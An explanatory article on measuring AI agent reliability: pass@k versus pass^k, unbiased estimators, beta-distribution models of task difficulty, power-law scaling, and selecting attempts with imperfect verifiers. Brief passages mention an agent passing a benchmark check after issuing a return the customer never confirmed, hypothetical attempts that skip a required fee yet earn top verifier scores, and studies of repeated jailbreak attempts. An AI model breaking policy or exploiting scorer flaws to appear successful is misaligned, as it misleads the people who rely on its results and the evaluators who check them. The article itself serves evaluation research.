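# Best-of-k capability and single-attempt reliability in AI agents

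## What it means to solve a task once and to solve it every time

Best-of-k capability is the share of tasks that an AI agent solves at least once in k tries. Single-attempt reliability is how often a single try succeeds. The two figures can differ widely for the same agent on the same tasks, and a published score may be either one.

Suppose a hotel guest asks an agent to move a booking to other dates. The agent has to find the right reservation, check that a room is free, read the hotel's change policy, charge any fee the policy sets, and then either make the change or explain why it cannot. If the agent tries this request ten times, each from the same starting point, and gets it right three times, it can do the task. But on that record, a guest who writes in once has about a 70% chance of getting a wrong date, a wrong fee or no change at all.

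### Agents and attempts

An agent here is a language model plus the software around it. That software, called the harness or scaffold, passes instructions to the model, carries out the tool calls the model writes (such as looking up a record or changing a field in a database), and feeds the results back. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together.

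An attempt is one run of the agent on a task, from a fresh start to a final result. The result is the state of the environment when the agent finishes, which may differ from what the agent reports in its closing message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the result is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The hotel request is modeled on tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 simulated business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). Its travel and hospitality tasks involve an average of 8.8 actions, and the agent must follow a 3,684-word policy document. When an attempt ends, a program inspects the databases and counts the task as solved only if every check passes, so an agent that moves the right booking but also edits another guest's record fails.

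Before each attempt, the test software restores the databases to their initial state and opens a separate session. Li and colleagues insist on this because attempts are not independent if a later one starts with records that an earlier one changed. Outside a benchmark, nobody restores the database, so an agent that has moved the wrong hotel booking and tries again faces a different and worse problem. The calculations for repeated attempts therefore apply to real use only where someone can undo a failed attempt or run the attempts on a copy first.

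### Why identical runs end differently

For each next token (a word or a piece of one), a language model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software then draws one at random, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely candidates, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that on commercial model services, repeated runs of the same input still differ at temperature 0. The differences come from rounding in floating-point arithmetic, parallel computation, and the way a server batches requests.

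Such tiny differences can grow in an agent, because every token becomes part of the context for all later ones. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 attempts at the 500 software-repair tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with three models, two harnesses and ten runs per configuration. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Averaging over 500 tasks cancels out much of the luck, whereas the result on a single task can flip between solved and unsolved from one run to the next.

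In one pair of their runs, for example, the same model tried twice, at temperature 0, to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical. At token 94 the wording diverged, with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other, and the model then issued different first commands. In one run, it went straight to a specific file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. In the other, it searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and succeeded.

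In these experiments, runs diverged later at temperature 0, but their scores were no more consistent. One agent also performed much worse. DeepSWE-preview, a model tuned for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 on the same harness.

Results also vary with the tools and the machine. A web search may return different pages an hour later, and a slow server may exceed a time limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. A success rate therefore depends on the whole configuration, and it is a bit imprecise to quote it as a property of the model alone.

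Users are another source of variation. Real customers word the same request differently, leave things out and answer questions badly. Benchmarks simulate them with a second language model. In Thinkingbox-Bench, the opening request is fixed, but the simulated customer withholds further facts until the agent asks for them, so an agent that doesn't ask may change the wrong thing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) isolates this source of variation in its customer-service tests. The databases respond identically and the customer's hidden instructions stay the same on every attempt, so only the sampled wording of the customer and agent varies. In one test, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. Airline policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead, however the conversation goes.

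*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on office software, reports very different outcomes from three runs of one model on the same task. It also reports that the model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs, which looks like a fixed inability rather than chance. More attempts would help an erratic agent but do almost nothing for one that fails the same way each time.

### The three measures

The per-task success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds. If k attempts are independent and p is the same for each, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. All k succeed with probability p^k.

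If p is 0.3 for the hotel booking, the probability that all ten attempts fail is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so the probability of at least one success is 97.2%. The probability that all ten succeed is 0.3^10, about 0.0006%, or one in 169,000.

| Attempts (k) | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 0.0006% |

Benchmarks contain many tasks, each with its own p, and the standard measures are averages over those tasks. Pass@1 is the average probability that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the average probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the average probability that all k attempts succeed. Both are calculated for each task and then averaged. Putting the average success rate into the formulas instead generally gives a different number, as Milletarì and Kundu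 (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

Pass^k is easier to understand if you think of each attempt as a request from a different customer. If an agent handles a request correctly with probability p, then p^10 is the chance that ten hotel guests who want the same change all get the correct result. Hotel chains and airlines face this situation every day. On Thinkingbox-Bench, with 20 attempts per task, Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of tasks at least once (pass@20) and 10.93% every time (pass^20). Li and colleagues call the difference between these scores the discovery-reliability gap.

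Pass@k comes from research on code generation. In *SPoC*, a study of turning pseudocode into working programs, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) reported a "success rate at B", the share of problems for which their system produced an accepted program within B trials. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted the measure as pass@k and gave it a better estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where an agent has to be right consistently.

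### Estimating the measures from a limited number of runs

The true p is unknown. What an evaluator has is n recorded runs of a task, c of them successful. The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to run the agent five times and note whether anything worked, but the answer then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues made 200 runs per task, more than the largest k they needed, and averaged over all the groups of k runs that one could pick from those 200. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a, the estimators for one task are:

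pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction in the first formula is the share of groups of k runs with no successes, and the fraction in the second is the share with only successes.

For the hotel booking, n is 10 and c is 3. There are 252 ways to pick five runs out of ten, and 21 of them draw only from the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. There are 45 possible pairs of runs, and both runs succeed in three of them, so pass^2 is 3/45, or 6.7%.

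A shorter formula for pass^k, also in use, raises the observed success rate c/n to the power k. For the booking, this gives 0.3², or 9%, rather than 6.7%, because it includes pairs in which a run is paired with itself. Ten runs make 100 ordered pairs if these self-pairs are allowed, and nine of the 100 are double successes. But three of those nine pair a successful run with itself, which gives no evidence about whether a second attempt would have worked. Excluding all ten self-pairs leaves six double successes among 90 pairs, or 6.7%.

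The short formula's answer of 9% is correct if the agent's true success rate is 0.3. But an evaluator knows only that three runs out of ten succeeded, and another ten runs might bring two successes or five. Squaring the observed rate raises the estimate more after a lucky batch than it lowers it after an unlucky one, so the short formula is too high on average. With a true rate of 0.3 and ten runs per batch, it averages 11.1%, while the longer formula averages exactly 9%. For pass@k, the shortcut is too low on average. Putting 0.3 into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 83.2%, compared with the 91.7% above.

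With many runs, the short formula and the unbiased estimator give nearly the same result. In *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, Schmid (2025) considers a flight-rebooking agent that succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts, and uses the short formula to estimate a 34.3% chance of three successes in a row. The unbiased estimate is 33.9%. The two methods differ noticeably at ten runs or fewer, which is all that many evaluators can afford.

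Neither formula can make up for a lack of data. If k equals n, the estimate for a single task can only be 0 or 1. The ten booking runs give a pass@10 of 100% and a pass^10 of zero, and neither is believable as a probability. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, found that model rankings by pass@k are unstable for similar reasons, especially as k approaches the number of runs. They prefer to report an estimated success rate with a range of uncertainty. For three successes in ten, the usual 95% range is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the agent would have only about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

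When an agent fails every attempt at a task, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k, though the agent's true success rate may be small rather than zero. The task may also be impossible to pass. Anthropic advises developers that when a frontier model fails all of a hundred attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

### Something has to pick the right attempt

If the agent attempts the hotel booking ten times, at least one result is correct 97.2% of the time. But the guest receives only one result, and if software picks it at random from the ten, it is correct 30% of the time, the same as if the agent had made a single attempt. Pass@k equals the user's chance of receiving a correct result only if something picks a correct attempt whenever there is one.

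Chen and colleagues, who popularised pass@k, described it as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". An oracle is a way of always identifying the correct attempts, such as a benchmark's hidden answer key. Chen and colleagues noted that code autocomplete has no oracle. The programmer has written no tests for the suggested code and wants to see only one suggestion, so the tool has to choose one with no way to check which works.

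In actual use, only a verifier is available, meaning any check that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt and that can err. It may be a set of tests, a second model, a rule or a person. The earliest version of the measure included one. The system of Kulal and colleagues could run its candidate programs on public test cases but had to submit a single final program, which was then tested on hidden cases too. A program that passed the public cases by accident but failed a hidden one counted as a failure. Their "success rate at B" therefore included the verifier's mistakes, whereas pass@k leaves them out because it is computed from the full answer key.

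Two further terms make the difference measurable. The oracle gap is the score with oracle selection among k attempts minus the score of a single attempt, or pass@k − pass@1. For the booking with ten attempts it is 97.2 − 30, or 67.2 percentage points. The recovered share is the fraction of that gap which a real verifier captures:

recovered share = (score with the verifier − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

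Suppose the hotel adds an automatic check that compares each attempt with the guest's request, and the attempt it selects is correct 60% of the time. That is 30 points better than a random pick, out of the 67.2 points that separate a random pick from an oracle, so the check recovers about 45% of the gap. On this measure an oracle scores 100% and a random pick scores zero. A check can score below zero if it favors attempts that look good but are wrong, and so does worse than a random pick.

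How much of an agent's best-of-k performance a verifier can recover depends on the kind of work. Yao and colleagues associate pass@k with tasks like code generation, where unit tests offer a good check, and proposed pass^k for work that demands consistency. A booking change is harder to verify. The agent's closing message and an orderly log of tool calls are both poor evidence of success. In the Thinkingbox experiments, many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the database. To tell a correct change from a plausible one, the verifier would need to determine what the guest wanted and what the policy allows, which is most of the original task.

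Even the oracle's verdicts are only as accurate as its answer key. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass their check after breaking a rule, for instance by issuing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in the successor to τ-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the one in the key.

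## Probability theory: why equal averages can hide very different agents

An agent with a pass@1 of 60% can have a pass@5 anywhere from 60% to 99% and a pass^5 anywhere from 8% to 60%. Both values depend on how its success rate varies from task to task.

Suppose two agents both average 60% on the same ten tasks. Agent A solves the same six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. Agent B solves each task 60% of the time.

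Agent A always succeeds on six of the ten tasks and always fails on the other four, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%, the same as its single-attempt success rate. Agent B fails all five attempts at a task with probability 0.4^5, or about 1%, so its pass@5 is 99.0%. It succeeds on all five with probability 0.6^5, so its pass^5 is only 7.8%.

These two agents are the extremes for a 60% average. The chance that five attempts at a task all fail can't be higher than the chance that one does, so at most 40% of tasks stay unsolved on average, as with agent A. The function (1 − p)^5 is convex in p (its graph curves upward), and the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average input, so variation between tasks raises the unsolved share above agent B's 1%. The same reasoning applied to p^5 gives the limits for pass^5.

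For two attempts, one further number settles everything. If m is the average success rate and v is the variance of the success rates across tasks, then:

pass^2 = m² + v

pass@2 = 2m − m² − v

Agent B's success rate is the same on every task, so its pass^2 is 36% and its pass@2 is 84%. Agent A's success rate has a variance of 0.24 across tasks, the most that a 60% average allows, and both its scores are 60%. For a given average, variance between tasks raises pass^2 and lowers pass@2 by the same amount. With more than two attempts, the average and variance are not enough to calculate the scores, which depend on the shape of the whole distribution of success rates.

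Training can also raise an agent's single-attempt score without a clear gain in its best-of-k score. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox-Bench before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards successful attempts. Pass@1 rose from 47.9% to 62.4% on the banking tasks, and it also rose in the other four business areas. But over the whole benchmark, the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions. They interpret these results to mean that training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

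### A model for the cases in between

Real agents usually have some tasks they nearly always solve, some they nearly always fail, and others in the middle. A beta distribution can describe many such mixtures with two numbers, α and β. Raising α moves the success rates towards 100%, and raising β moves them towards zero. The average is α/(α + β), and the success rates cluster more tightly around it as α + β grows.

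Beta(6, 4) and Beta(0.6, 0.4) both have an average of 60%. Under Beta(6, 4), about four fifths of tasks have a success rate between 40% and 80%, and fewer than 1% have one above 90%. Beta(0.6, 0.4) is U-shaped, so success rates cluster near 0% and 100%. The agent succeeds more than 90% of the time on about 30% of tasks and less than 10% of the time on another 13%.

| Success rates across tasks | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
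|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: 100% on six tasks, 0% on four | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Beta(0.6, 0.4): many easy and many hard tasks | 60% | 83.2% | 34.4% |
| Beta(6, 4): most tasks near the average | 60% | 97.2% | 12.6% |
| Agent B: 60% on every task | 60% | 99.0% | 7.8% |

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, used the beta distribution to explain pass@k curves for language models on mathematics and coding problems. In the notation used here, his fits gave an α around 0.35 and a β between 2 and 20, which puts most problems at low success rates. The 60% average in the table is an illustration, and success rates on a hard benchmark can be much more lopsided.

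The intraclass correlation measures where an agent lies between A and B. It is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than from chance within a task, so it is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B. In the beta model it equals 1/(α + β + 1), which gives 0.5 for the U-shaped Beta(0.6, 0.4) and 0.09 for Beta(6, 4). *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 on the agent benchmark GAIA, depending on the model, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of retrieval and reasoning. These values are all closer to the U-shaped case's 0.5 than to agent B's 0.

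But the intraclass correlation alone doesn't measure reliability. Mustahsan and colleagues advise developers who swap one component agent for another to trust a gain in accuracy only if this correlation also improves. Suppose a developer replaces agent A with an agent that solves every task 95% of the time. The correlation drops from 1 to 0, although pass@1 rises to 95%, pass^5 to 77% and pass@5 to almost 100%. By their rule, the developer should distrust the new agent, which seems wrong to me because it is better on all three pass scores.

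### What a failed attempt teaches

When an attempt fails, the agent's chance of succeeding on the next one depends on why it failed. Agent B fails by chance, so its next attempt still has a 60% chance of success. Agent A fails only on the four tasks it can never solve, so retrying won't help.

The beta model gives the values in between. Each failure on the task adds 1 to β, and each success adds 1 to α. Starting from Beta(0.6, 0.4), one failure gives Beta(0.6, 1.4), which lowers the expected success rate from 60% to 30%, and a second failure lowers it to 20%. Starting from Beta(6, 4), the expected success rate falls only to 54.5% and then to 50%. Hariri and colleagues use the same rule to estimate success rates from a few runs, but they start by treating every success rate as equally likely (α = β = 1), so one failure lowers the estimate from 50% to 33%.

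The success rate falls on retries because the remaining tasks are harder, even though the agent is unchanged. Suppose it tries 100 tasks once each under Beta(0.6, 0.4) and fails 40. It has solved most of the easy tasks, so many of those left are hard. A second attempt solves about 12 of the 40, and a third solves between five and six of the remaining 28. Under Beta(6, 4), the second attempt solves about 22 of the 40, and the third solves about nine of the remaining 18. The success rate of retries therefore falls fastest when most tasks are either easy or nearly impossible for the agent.

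The scores in the table follow from these updates. Under Beta(0.6, 0.4), the chance of failure is 40% on the first attempt, then 70%, 80%, 85% and 88% after one, two, three and four failures. Multiplying these gives a 16.8% chance of five failures, so pass@5 is 83.2%. Each success likewise raises the expected success rate, from 60% to 80% after the first, so pass^5 is 34.4%, compared with 7.8% for agent B.

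### Dividing the work between agent and people

Agent A is easier to deploy, because people can take over the tasks it fails. If the ten tasks are kinds of hotel request and guests send 100 of each every month, staff handle the four kinds agent A can't do, and the other 600 requests need no checking. Agent B also gets 400 requests wrong, but they are scattered over all ten kinds, so staff have to check all 1,000 to find them.

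Agent B is the better choice if results can be checked easily and accurately and failed attempts do no harm. With five attempts per request, it would give a correct result for 99% of requests, whereas agent A would stay at 60% however often it tried.

To divide the work, the hotel has to find out which kinds of request are safe, and a short trial may not be enough. An agent with a true success rate of 74% succeeds in all ten of ten attempts about 5% of the time. How much to trust such a record depends on how the agent's success rates vary across its other tasks. After ten straight successes, the expected success rate is 96% if those rates follow Beta(0.6, 0.4), but only 80% if they follow Beta(6, 4).

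*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, includes a small measured case that resembles agent A. On one class of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equaled its pass@3, so it either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed on all three. Three attempts are weak evidence of such consistency, though, because a model with a 90% success rate on a task would still succeed three times in a row 73% of the time.

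### Why pass@k curves often follow power laws

On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails decays exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with each new attempt. At a success rate of 60%, all ten attempts fail in only about one of every 9,500 sets of ten. Averaged over many tasks, the chance that every attempt fails often falls far more slowly, along a power law, in which making ten times as many attempts divides it by a constant factor. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained how the average can follow a power law even though the chance decays exponentially on each task.

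Suppose an agent makes independent attempts at three tasks, with success rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the first task is almost certainly solved, but the second has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved and the third a 90% chance. After 1,000 attempts, the second is almost certainly solved too, and the third has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved. Each task's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially, but the harder tasks keep the average up after the easier ones are almost certainly solved.

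The tasks still unsolved after k attempts are roughly those with a success rate below 1/k, so how quickly the average improves depends on how many tasks have success rates near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law k^(−b) if and only if the density of success rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1). For a beta distribution, b equals α.

If success rates across tasks follow a Beta(0.6, 0.4) distribution, 11.2% of tasks remain unsolved after ten attempts, 2.8% after 100 and 0.7% after 1,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by about four. If every task has the same success rate, as with agent B, the unsolved share falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

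Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on data from *Large Language Monkeys*, an earlier study of repeated sampling in which the small Pythia models made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 math problems. As the number of attempts grew, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, but the average across problems fell as a power law. The fitted exponents for −log(pass@k), which is close to the unsolved share when that share is small, ranged from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. At an exponent of 0.37, making ten times as many attempts reduces −log(pass@k) only by a factor of 2.3.

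They also explained why, in a study of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse), the failure rate of jailbreak attempts fell faster than any power law for one model, Llama 3 8B. Every prompt had worked on that model within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts. Any finite benchmark must eventually depart from a power law too. Once there are enough attempts to solve the hardest solvable task, the failure rate either drops exponentially or levels off at the share of tasks the agent can never solve.

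It is less clear why so many benchmarks have the right kind of tail. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report a neat power law than a messy curve. Both explanations give us reason not to expect the pattern on every benchmark.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the beta model can predict pass@k from few attempts. It fits the model to counts of successes and failures on mathematics, coding and jailbreaking problems, then compares the predictions with results from 10,000 attempts per problem. The beta model's predictions were closer than those from fitting a straight line to the logarithms, a common method that sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The paper's fitting procedure also used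 more of its attempts on the hardest problems, so the beta distribution may not explain all of the improvement. None of the datasets involves an agent using tools on a long task.

### Independent attempts and a fixed set of tasks

Kazdan and colleagues point out that assuming independent attempts excludes agents that reflect on their failures, repair code after seeing an error message, or adapt a jailbreak to the model's last reply. Such a retry may be more likely to succeed than the first attempt, or less likely if the agent builds on its earlier mistake.

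Levi modeled attempts as correlated, which makes repeated attempts less useful than independent ones. In one setting of his formula, ten attempts count as only 2.9 independent ones, so Agent B would still fail 7% of tasks after ten attempts, instead of 0.01%. Levi found that this model fits the measured pass@k curves about as well as the beta model does. An evaluator therefore needs the results for each task, not just the curve, to tell whether the curve flattens because some tasks are very hard or because the attempts repeat the same errors.

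The other assumption is that the set of tasks is fixed. More runs give a better estimate of an agent's success rate on those tasks, but not on tasks outside the set. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average success rate of 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent evidence gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the average is used to estimate success on the wider population of tasks from which the 20 came, the margin is about 14 points, and extra runs of the same tasks barely reduce it.

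The mix of tasks also affects pass@1. In another of their examples, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one kind of task and 80% of the time on another. If three quarters of the tasks are the harder kind, its pass@1 is 35%. With the proportions reversed, the same agent scores 65%.

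## Theory of selection: what a fallible verifier can and cannot recover

Suppose the hotel's automatic check accepts 90% of correct booking changes and 10% of wrong ones. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, then out of 1,000 attempts the check accepts 270 of the 300 correct ones and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so 79% of the accepted attempts are correct. On harder requests, where the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, the same check accepts 45 correct attempts and 95 wrong ones per 1,000, so only 32% of the accepted attempts are correct.

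Bayes' rule gives the general formula. With p for the per-task success rate, s for the probability that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and f for its false acceptance rate:

accepted accuracy = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The formula is easier to use with odds. Before the check, the odds that an attempt is correct are p to 1 − p, or 3 to 7 for the booking. Acceptance multiplies them by s/f, which is 9 here, so they become 27 to 7.

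An accuracy of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which requires s/f = 231. If s stays at 0.9, f must be about 0.4%, so the check can pass only about one wrong attempt in 250. For the harder request, f must be about 0.05%. Accepting more of the correct attempts helps little. Raising s from 0.9 to 1 increases the accepted accuracy from 79% to 81%, whereas halving f increases it to 89%.

### Retrying until an attempt passes

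If the hotel can undo a rejected attempt, the agent can try again. Each new attempt has a 27% chance of being correct and passing, a 7% chance of being wrong and passing, and a 66% chance of rejection. The ratio of 27 to 7 is the same on every attempt, so retrying makes it more likely that the guest gets a result but doesn't make that result more trustworthy. The probability of a correct result within k attempts is:

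accepted accuracy × (1 − (1 − a)^k), where a = ps + (1 − p)f

Here, a is the chance that a single attempt passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds if the agent makes all k attempts first and software then picks one at random from those that pass.

| Attempts allowed | Correct result | Wrong result | Nothing accepted | Correct with an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
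| 1 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 66.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 44.8% | 11.6% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 69.5% | 18.0% | 12.5% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 78.2% | 20.3% | 1.6% | 97.2% |
| No limit | 79.4% | 20.6% | 0% | 100% |

With ten attempts, the check recovers about 72% of the oracle gap. Almost all of the rest comes from wrong results that the check accepted, which further attempts can't fix.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argued that this puts a ceiling on what repeated attempts can achieve, whatever the computing budget. A weak agent therefore can't catch up with a strong one whose single-attempt success rate is above the weak agent's accepted accuracy. An agent that gets 85% of booking changes right the first time beats the 30% agent with this check, even if the weaker agent has unlimited retries. Stroebl and colleagues found such pairs of models when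 they tested the argument on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems.

The ceiling matters less when false acceptances are rare and attempts are few. Iyengar proved that false acceptances lower the chance of a correct result by at most k(1 − p)f. For ten attempts at the booking with an f of 0.1%, the loss is at most 0.7 percentage points.

### Why late acceptances are less accurate

Over a mixed set of tasks, accepted accuracy falls as the agent makes more attempts, because retries go mostly to the harder tasks.

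Agent A from the previous section always solves six of its ten tasks and never the other four, while agent B solves each one 60% of the time. With the hotel's check, 93% of the results accepted on the first attempt are correct for both agents. Agent B stays at 93% however often it retries. Agent A gets worse with retries because any result the check accepts on the four tasks it can't solve is wrong. Within five attempts, the check accepts a wrong result on 41% of those tasks, and the accuracy of agent A's accepted results drops to 79%. With unlimited retries it drops to 60%, the same as without the check.

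Stroebl and colleagues worked through a less extreme case, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model succeeds 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the set, and 13% of the time on hard tasks, which make up the rest. The verifier accepts every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. On these figures, 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct. Hard tasks then make up 83% of the tasks that still have no accepted program, so only 58% of the programs accepted on the second attempt are correct, and 42% on the third.

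With unlimited retries, the share of tasks with a correct program rises from 56% to 72%, but the accuracy of accepted programs falls from 84% to 72%. Whether the extra retries are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should stop after two attempts.

The hotel could therefore hand a request to its staff after the second rejection, when the request is probably hard, instead of letting the agent retry until an attempt passes.

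### Accepting or rejecting compared with ranking

Many verifiers produce a score instead of a verdict. Software can set a threshold and accept the first attempt that reaches it, or make k attempts and return the highest-scoring one. The second method, ranking, always returns a result, so if the agent can't do the task at all, it delivers a wrong result every time. In the same situation, the hotel's pass/fail check delivers a wrong result in 65% of cases after ten attempts and otherwise leaves the request for a person.

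A verifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between its two kinds of error. Each threshold gives one point, with f on the horizontal axis and s on the vertical. A very strict threshold passes almost nothing, so its point lies near the origin, and loosening the threshold moves the point up and to the right. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a given task, the accuracy of both methods depends only on the agent's success rate and this curve.

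Accept-or-reject selection uses a single point on the curve, whose s and f go into the formula for accepted accuracy. Ranking uses the whole curve. It goes wrong when a wrong attempt scores higher than the other k − 1, which leads to the formula that Dorner and colleagues derived:

accuracy of ranking = 1 − k(1 − p) ∫ ψ(f)^(k−1) df

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − s(f)) is the probability that an attempt scores below the threshold at that point.

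With two attempts, both are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). When exactly one is correct, the probability that ranking picks it equals the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random correct attempt outscores a random wrong one (counting ties as half). If the area is 0.9, ranking two attempts at the booking gives a success rate of 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.9, or 46.8%, compared with 51% for an oracle. The recovered share for two attempts is twice the area minus 1, here 80%, whatever the agent's success rate.

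With more attempts, the area is no longer enough. Here are three made-up verifiers for the hotel, each with an area of 0.9:

- The pass/fail check accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, and software breaks ties at random.
- The strict scorer gives its top score to 80% of correct attempts and to no wrong ones. Everything else gets the same low score.
- The surface scorer measures how well the outcome matches the guest's wishes. Its top scores go to the 10% of wrong attempts that skip a fee the policy requires. Correct attempts come next, and all other wrong attempts score lowest.

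| Attempts ranked | Strict scorer | Pass/fail check | Surface scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| 5 | 76.6% | 70.0% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 94.1% | 78.2% | 47.4% |
| 50 | 100% | 79.4% | 2.7% |

The three verifiers give the same accuracy with two attempts but very different accuracy with 50. With many attempts, the winner nearly always comes from the very top of the score range, so accuracy depends on the share of attempts there that are correct. Dorner and colleagues showed that this share depends on the slope m of the ROC curve at the origin, and that the accuracy of ranking tends towards mp/(mp + 1 − p) as the number of attempts grows. For the pass/fail check, m is 9, which gives the same 79.4% as before. For the surface scorer, m is zero, so the limit is also zero. The strict scorer's curve starts at a height of 0.8 instead of at zero, so its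 limit is 100%. As its threshold becomes stricter, accept-or-reject selection reaches the same limits.

A developer can't predict from the results of a few attempts how a verifier will perform with many. Dorner and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the ROC curve, the same early results are compatible with a final accuracy near zero or near 100%. In one of their tests, on a school-level math problem, ranking attempts with different verifiers gave almost the same accuracy for up to three attempts, but the accuracies diverged with more.

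They also proved that if the ROC curve is concave (it never gets steeper from left to right), accept-or-reject selection is at least as accurate as ranking for the same average number of attempts. With the hotel's pass/fail check, retrying until acceptance takes 2.9 attempts on average and gives 79% accuracy, whereas ranking three attempts gives 58%. But the retries have to run one after another, and nobody knows in advance how many attempts a request will take.

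### When more attempts make ranking worse

The surface scorer's accuracy peaks at about 60% with five attempts and then falls sharply. Each attempt has only a 7% chance of skipping the fee, but an attempt that does so always gets the top score, and 50 attempts will almost certainly include one. Selecting harder for an imperfect score eventually lowers the true quality of what gets selected, which is called over-optimisation.

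Dorner and colleagues showed that, when results are either right or wrong, ranking can get worse with more attempts only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that some band of scores contains a smaller share of correct attempts than a band below it. A fixed threshold avoids the collapse in this example. If the hotel accepts everything that scores at least as high as a correct attempt, the surface scorer passes every correct attempt and 10% of wrong ones, and accuracy among accepted attempts stays at 81% however many attempts the agent makes.

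Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the problem for reward models, which are trained to score other models' outputs. They ranked outputs by one reward model and judged the winners by a separate "gold" score that stood in for true quality. The coefficients of their fitted curves changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so they could predict the peak gold score. The gold score may itself differ from true quality, though, and a hotel would have no such score to use in deciding when to stop.

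Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-k selection can fall increasingly short of the best achievable result as k grows, even when the average error in the scores is small. In the case they constructed, the shortfall is at least about 0.17 × ε × √k, where ε² is the mean squared error of the scores, so quadrupling the number of attempts doubles this minimum.

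A verifier with a small average error can still be badly wrong about rare attempts. Suppose 0.3% of attempts are wrong but earn the top score. They hardly affect the average error, and the chance that one of them is selected is only 3% with ten attempts, but it rises to 95% with 1,000. Huang and colleagues' bound describes a worst case, and a verifier whose rare errors are mostly undeserved low scores would do much better.

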